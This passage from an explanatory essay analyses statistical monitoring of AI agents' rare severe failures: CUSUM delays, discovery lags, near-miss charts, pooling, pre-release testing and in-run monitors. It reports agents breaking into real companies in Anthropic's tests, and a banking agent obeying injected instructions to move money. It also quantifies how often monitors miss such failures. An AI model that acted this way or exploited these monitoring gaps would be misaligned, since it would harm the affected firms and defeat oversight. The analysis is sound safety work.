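Neuburger and colleagues likewise accept shorter intervals for rare operations, because even a short interval in patients lasts a long time on the calendar.

A very busy provider has the opposite problem. At a million tasks a day and a baseline of 1 failure in 10,000, 144 baseline gaps pass in 35 hours, so its staff would face a false alarm every day or two. To have only one a year, the provider needs an interval of 36,500 baseline gaps between false alarms. By the formulas, it would then take about 21.5 baseline gaps to detect a doubling of the failure rate, which is 43 failures in about five hours. That is nearly three times as many failures before the alarm as in the first table.

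### Failures found months later

A failure can't go on the chart until someone has discovered it. Discovery took about three months for the earliest break-in that Anthropic reported in July 2026, and more than six months for the one added in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

If every failure is discovered three months late, the alarm also comes three months late. For the agent that does 1,000 tasks a day with a baseline failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the average delay rises from 75 days to 165. By then about 33 severe failures have happened, but only 15 are on the chart.

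Late discovery of failures hurts a busy provider more, because its chart adds so little delay. Suppose a provider runs a million tasks a day and one in a million fails severely. If that rate doubles, the chart needs 7.5 days of complete records to detect the change. If failures are discovered three months late, detection takes about 98 days, and about 195 severe failures occur in that time.

When discovery lags vary, the recorded failure rate rises gradually as well as late. Suppose discovery takes three months on average, but some failures surface at once and others after a year. Three months after the true rate doubles, the operator would be discovering failures at roughly 1.6 times the baseline rate instead of twice.

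Nearly all of the lag in Anthropic's first three incidents was time before anyone looked, since the search found them within about a day. An operator that searched its records every three months would find failures about 45 days late on average, and one that searched every week would find them three or four days late. A weekly search adds little to a chart delay of 75 days, but it would account for most of the total delay for a provider whose chart needs only hours.

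### Versions that change before the alarm

An agent may also change before its chart signals. Its operator can rewrite the instructions or add a tool at any time, and even without such changes, the agent stays the same only as long as its underlying model does.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company retires its models, many of which have a date in their names. Five models dated 2025 have a retirement date, each 12 to 14 months after the date in the model's name. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, both dated early 2024, lasted 22 and 25 months. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

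New versions arrive much more often than old ones retire. Anthropic gives each current model an earliest retirement date, which appears to be a year after release. For what looks like the Opus line, these dates run from November 2026 to September 2027 and are six to ten weeks apart, which suggests a new version about every two months.

An operator that switches to each new version as it appears therefore uses each one for about 60 days, and an operator that keeps a version until it is retired uses it for about 400 days. The table gives the workload needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate within those times. The last column is for an operator that has no baseline and must first collect 30 failures, which takes 30 baseline gaps.

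| Baseline rate | Tasks per day to detect a doubling in 60 days | Tasks per day to detect it in 400 days | Tasks per day to collect a baseline and then detect it in 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 19 | 94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,250 | 190 | 940 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,900 | 9,400 |

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 tasks a day, replaces each version of its agent after 60 days, and compares each new version with the old one's rate of 1 severe error in 10,000 tasks. If a new version makes severe errors twice as often, the chart takes 75 days on average to signal, about two weeks after that version has been replaced. The chart signals within the 60 days a little under half the time.

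Staying on one version longer helps, unless the operator also has to learn the baseline from that version. Collecting 30 failures for the baseline takes 300 days. If the failure rate doubled on day 300, the chart would signal around day 375, shortly before the model's retirement. With the three-month discovery lag, the signal would come after retirement.

### Who could use such a chart

A firm whose agent does 100 tasks a day could not detect a doubling of rare failures soon enough to be useful. At a baseline of 1 in 10,000, it has one severe failure every 100 days on average. Over 60 days with one version, it has a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and still a 30% chance if the rate has doubled. Even with Bourke's shortest interval, a CUSUM would take about a year to signal the doubling. Collecting 30 failures for a baseline would take more than eight years, so the firm would have to get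 its baseline from elsewhere.

The firm could detect a tenfold rise in the failure rate in about 42 days, after four failures. At the baseline rate, the chance of four or more failures in 42 days is about one in 1,100. A firm used to about one failure every three months would hardly need a chart to notice the change.

A firm with the same workload and a less reliable agent would detect a change sooner. If the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, a doubling of that rate takes 75 days to detect, and a year's work is enough to collect a baseline as well. But a firm that has seen 30 severe failures in a year probably has more urgent work than building a chart.

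A provider with a million tasks a day could usefully chart severe failures at any baseline in the first table, and could detect rises too small for a smaller operator to detect. For example, if severe failures doubled in a tenth of its work, perhaps among customers who use one particular tool, the overall rate would rise by 10%. At a baseline of 1 in 10,000 and one false alarm a year, the formulas give a delay of about nine days, with about 950 severe failures in that time. A slightly better failure detector could also cause a rise that small, so the provider would have to rule that out before attributing the rise to the agent.

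Even monitoring millions of transcripts is not enough to quickly detect a change in the rate of the rarest failures. Anthropic's widest search found one break-in per 120 million transcripts. If that were the true baseline, a CUSUM would need about 900 million transcripts to detect a doubling, nearly twice as many as the company searched. At a million transcripts a day, detection would take about two and a half years, and about 15 more break-ins would happen in that time.

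## What can be done when the chart would be too slow?

An operator whose chart would take months to signal can investigate each severe failure as it happens, chart a more frequent type of event, pool its records with other operators, or test the agent before release. Each option is faster but relies on an assumption that a chart of severe failures doesn't need.

### Investigating every failure

An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day and fails severely once in 10,000 tasks has a severe failure every ten days on average. If an update adds a fault that doubles this rate, the chart takes about 75 days and 15 failures to signal. But the new fault causes its first failure after ten days on average, and the operator can repair it then if investigators find the cause. If they find the cause after only half of the fault's failures, the repair comes after about 20 days on average. The operator still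 needs the chart to detect a rise with no single cause, such as when a model has become slightly more careless at everything.

Investigating a failure is worthwhile whether or not failures have become more frequent, because it can show what made the failure possible. Shewhart's distinction between common and special causes seems to be a reason not to do this, since an operator that reacts to every failure may be chasing noise. But in Anthropic's tests, closing the open internet connection was the right response even though chance helped decide which runs used it to break into real companies.

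Treating one failure as evidence about the rate would be a mistake. An operator that went back to the previous version after every severe failure would do so every ten days even if nothing had changed, and no version would run long enough to show whether it was safer.

Investigators can also mistake a common circumstance for a cause, as they may have done with the lapses in care in the American infection trial. An agent's operator can compare failed tasks with the thousands that succeeded, and can rerun a failed task on a copy of the system. If the agent fails in 30 of 100 reruns, the task contains a persistent hazard. If it fails in none, its chance of failing at that task is probably below 3%, and there may be no specific fault to fix.

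Monitors can produce far more findings than people can investigate, so the operator also has to sort them by severity. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, sorted findings using fixed rules based on a four-level military scale. In 220 runs of an early-stage auditing agent on synthetic documents, 243 findings went to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking.

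This shows that sorting can cut the workload, but not that it picks out the right findings. The researchers planted errors in some documents, but their monitors could not tell runs with those documents from clean ones because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Most of the researchers also work for a vendor in this field.

### Charting near misses

A precursor is an event that could have led to a severe failure but didn't, such as a near miss or a dangerous action that a safeguard blocked. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes how the nuclear industry learns from precursors. Nuclear accidents are so rare that their absence is a noisy measure of safety, but there have been hundreds of significant precursors. Analysts judge how close a miss each precursor was by estimating how likely it was to end in an accident.

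Suppose the agent has 50 near misses for every severe failure, or one near miss in 200 tasks. With a false alarm every 3.9 years, as before, a CUSUM of near misses would detect a doubling of their rate in about 3.5 days. On average, fewer than one severe failure would happen in that time, instead of 15.

Charting near misses works only if the ratio of near misses to severe failures stays the same. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive action in one task in 200, and a safeguard blocks 98% of the attempts. The other 2% are severe failures, which occur in one task in 10,000. If the safeguard weakens and blocks only 96%, severe failures double, while blocked actions fall by about 2%, which no chart would detect. A stricter safeguard that blocks more harmless actions would make the agent look more dangerous. An operator should therefore chart all attempts, blocked or not, and test the safeguard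 separately.

The best evidence for a stable ratio of minor to severe events comes from workplaces. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) finds that accidents in every category of occupation, including mining, follow a power law, meaning that they become rarer in a regular way as they get larger. It concludes that minor and major accidents share an underlying cause, so reducing minor ones would also reduce major ones. This agrees with Heinrich's older "accident triangle" theory, which places a few severe accidents above many minor ones.

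But a power law describes how many accidents of each size happened, not how preventing the small ones affects the large ones. Better gloves in a mine would prevent many cuts without making the roof less likely to collapse.

There is even less evidence for AI agents. OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. By the rule of three, this suggests more than 300 moderate alerts for each one at the highest level, but nobody knows whether that ratio is the same for every model. Checking whether an update has changed the ratio takes about as many severe failures as charting them directly. An operator can use a chart of near misses as an early warning, but has to justify the ratio by understanding how near misses turn into failures.

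### Pooling deployments

Ten companies that each give the same agent 100 tasks a day could pool their data in one chart. At a baseline of one severe error in 10,000 tasks, they would detect a doubling of the error rate in 75 days, while each company alone would take about two years.

That gain applies only to changes that affect every company, such as a new version of the underlying model. If one company's failure rate doubles, the total rises by only 10%. The table compares the two arrangements. Each chart is designed for the change in its row, and all the charts together give one false alarm every 3.9 years.

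| Change in failure rate | Ten separate charts | One pooled chart |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles at every company | More than half a year until the first chart signals | 75 days |
| Doubles at one company | About 2 years | About 2 years |
| Rises tenfold at one company | 42 days | 86 days |

Pooling doesn't help detect a problem at a single company, and it delays the detection of a large rise there. The companies could run both pooled and separate charts if they accepted more false alarms. They should also record where each failure happened. If one company's rate rises tenfold, it will have about half of all the failures, and investigators would probably notice that before the pooled chart signalled.

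The companies also have to share their task counts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of work or tool calls. Companies rarely record exposure for AI systems, and Pan and colleagues call for public registries that record it. If the companies' baseline rates differ, the chart should count expected failures instead of tasks.

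Pooled failures may also cluster and cause false alarms. Pan and colleagues note that records from real use can vary more than random failures would, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If companies update on different dates, their pooled records will also mix different versions of the agent.

### Charting cost as well as time

A chart of gaps counts an agent deleting one customer's data the same as an agent deleting a thousand customers' data. Statisticians have developed charts that detect a change in either the time between events or their "amplitude", meaning size or cost. In the pipeline study, Ahmad and colleagues divided the cost of each accident by the time since the previous one. An accident that costs $10,000 after ten days gives the same value, $1,000 a day, as one that costs $1,000 after one day.

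The chart can detect failures that become more costly without becoming more frequent. But each signal depends on a single failure, so the chart is about as slow as a chart of single gaps. Suppose costs and gaps are independent and exponentially distributed, and the chart gives a false alarm every 370 failures. If the average cost doubles, the chart takes about 186 failures to signal, or about 93 if the failure rate doubles too. A short gap can also cause a signal even when the failure cost little.

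Ahmad and colleagues expect costs to be lower when accidents come close together, and in their simulations the chart detects changes sooner when this link is stronger. When accidents came faster than at baseline, however, the chart needed 33 failures before it signaled if costs stayed the same and 52 if they also doubled. This is hard to explain. Faster accidents and higher costs both raise the cost per day, so doubling the costs should have shortened the delay. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how much the method helps.

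An agent's operator could measure an error's size by the number of customers affected, which is often known before the full cost. Plotting the gaps between errors and the sizes of errors on separate charts shows which has changed, while plotting only their ratio does not.

### Testing before release

Testing can find a dangerous agent before it harms anyone. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tasks. The operator can run many tests at once instead of waiting for real work to supply that many.

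*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 clean tests keep the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 1% failure rate below 5%. It takes 458 clean tests to raise the odds tenfold that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. Both numbers grow in proportion as failures get rarer, so the same tenfold increase takes about 46,000 clean tests at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the 1% rate but far too small for 1 in 10,000.

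A test with no failures is weak evidence about which of two versions fails less often. If the old version fails once in 50,000 tasks on average, it has a 55% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. A new version that fails twice as often still has a 30% chance.

Testing that finds some kinds of failure may still miss others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. The tester keeps updating an upper bound on the probability that the next input will cause a new kind of failure, and stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The rule assumes that test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution, so it applies to real use only if real tasks resemble the tests.

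A clean record is also weaker evidence if an agent can build on partial success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it never reaches the next one. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports the same limit for only ten attempts.

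Suppose each attempt at a milestone has a 1% chance of success. An agent that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, and has about a one in a million chance of getting them in 100 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, and has about a 2% chance. Testers should therefore use the higher figure for an agent that saves its work between sessions. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot check.

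### Forecasting from smaller tests

Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 by running a model repeatedly may take about a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Searching for a failure is quicker, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one does not show how probable it is.

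A model may answer the same request safely 99 times and harmfully once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gets more information from each test by estimating the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour, even if the model never shows it in testing. It then uses the ten requests with the highest probabilities to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce that behaviour.

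Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

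Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method underestimated the risk of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Errors of up to a factor of ten are still large for an operator worried about a doubling of the risk.

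The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, and they depend heavily on which ten requests score highest. Jones and colleagues also tested harmful actions, such as seeking power, but only through multiple-choice questions. They suggest tracking the highest probability during real use, which would show a model getting closer to a failure before it failed.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples than testing the original model directly would need. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

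Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 100 of 500 samples, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is then (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Testing each request only once can underestimate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it had one attempt at each. With 10,000 attempts at each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use.

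*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such estimates can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures the original can. Angell and colleagues studied single replies, not agents. The estimates would probably be much less stable for agents, because a run may involve thousands of actions and the correction multiplies together the changes at every step. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which most operators don't have.

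### Alarms during a run

Another approach is to monitor the agent while it is working and stop it before it does damage. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies a CUSUM to the steps of a single run. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each step, then adds up how far the actual steps depart from its predictions. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit that few healthy runs reach.

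Dubey developed the monitor on 2,823 runs and then tried it on another group's benchmark, which had 771 failed runs. With a limit meant to give false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as an alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs. It missed so many mainly because there was too little time, as 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. When at least nine steps remained, it caught 51%.

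The monitor also gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when Dubey fitted it to one model and used it on another. Companies that want to pool their alarms would therefore have to fit the monitor to each deployment first.

If one run in 10,000 fails severely, a 5% false-alarm rate would give people about 500 false alarms to check for each failure, so an automatic response is more practical. Dubey's system returned flagged runs to an earlier step and continued from there, which rescued 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when it simply tried again. These were ordinary failures, such as wrong answers, and a severe failure may be impossible to undo.

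A high detection rate can also be misleading. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replays recorded runs of a coding agent through a monitor that looks for patterns such as repeated loops. The monitor intervened after 32% of a run on average and caught 95.5% of the failures. But the runs it flagged were only about 2% more likely to fail than runs in general, because most runs failed. A stricter setting gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failures.

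Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed 48 recorded runs of a banking agent. Each run had four tasks, and malicious instructions given to the agent often made it transfer money or change a password without permission. Singh tried one monitor set to detect a violation rate of 50% and another that covered a range of rates. Either monitor could permanently stop the agent.

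The monitors gave no false alarms on 48 runs without malicious instructions. But 35% of the attacked runs ended before the first monitor gave an alarm, and 48% ended before the second did. The agent committed an average of 2.00 violations per run without a monitor and 1.56 with either one. In a set of 50 runs with eight tasks each, 66% ended without an alarm from the first monitor and 72% without one from the second.

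The first monitor was late because it needed at least two violations to raise an alarm. Each violation added 2.3 to its evidence score, each safe task subtracted 0.64, and the alarm threshold was 3.0. Violations were also far more common in these runs than severe failures would be in ordinary work. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would almost never fail twice in a short deployment, so the monitor would have nothing to detect until it was too late.

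Singh concludes that short deployments can't rely on statistical monitoring alone and also need limits on what the agent can access, along with checks while it runs. An agent without permission to delete live data can't delete it, even on its first task. It also can't do legitimate work that needs the permission, so some tasks will have to wait for a person's approval. The operator has to check that the limits are in place, since Anthropic's test runs had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have.
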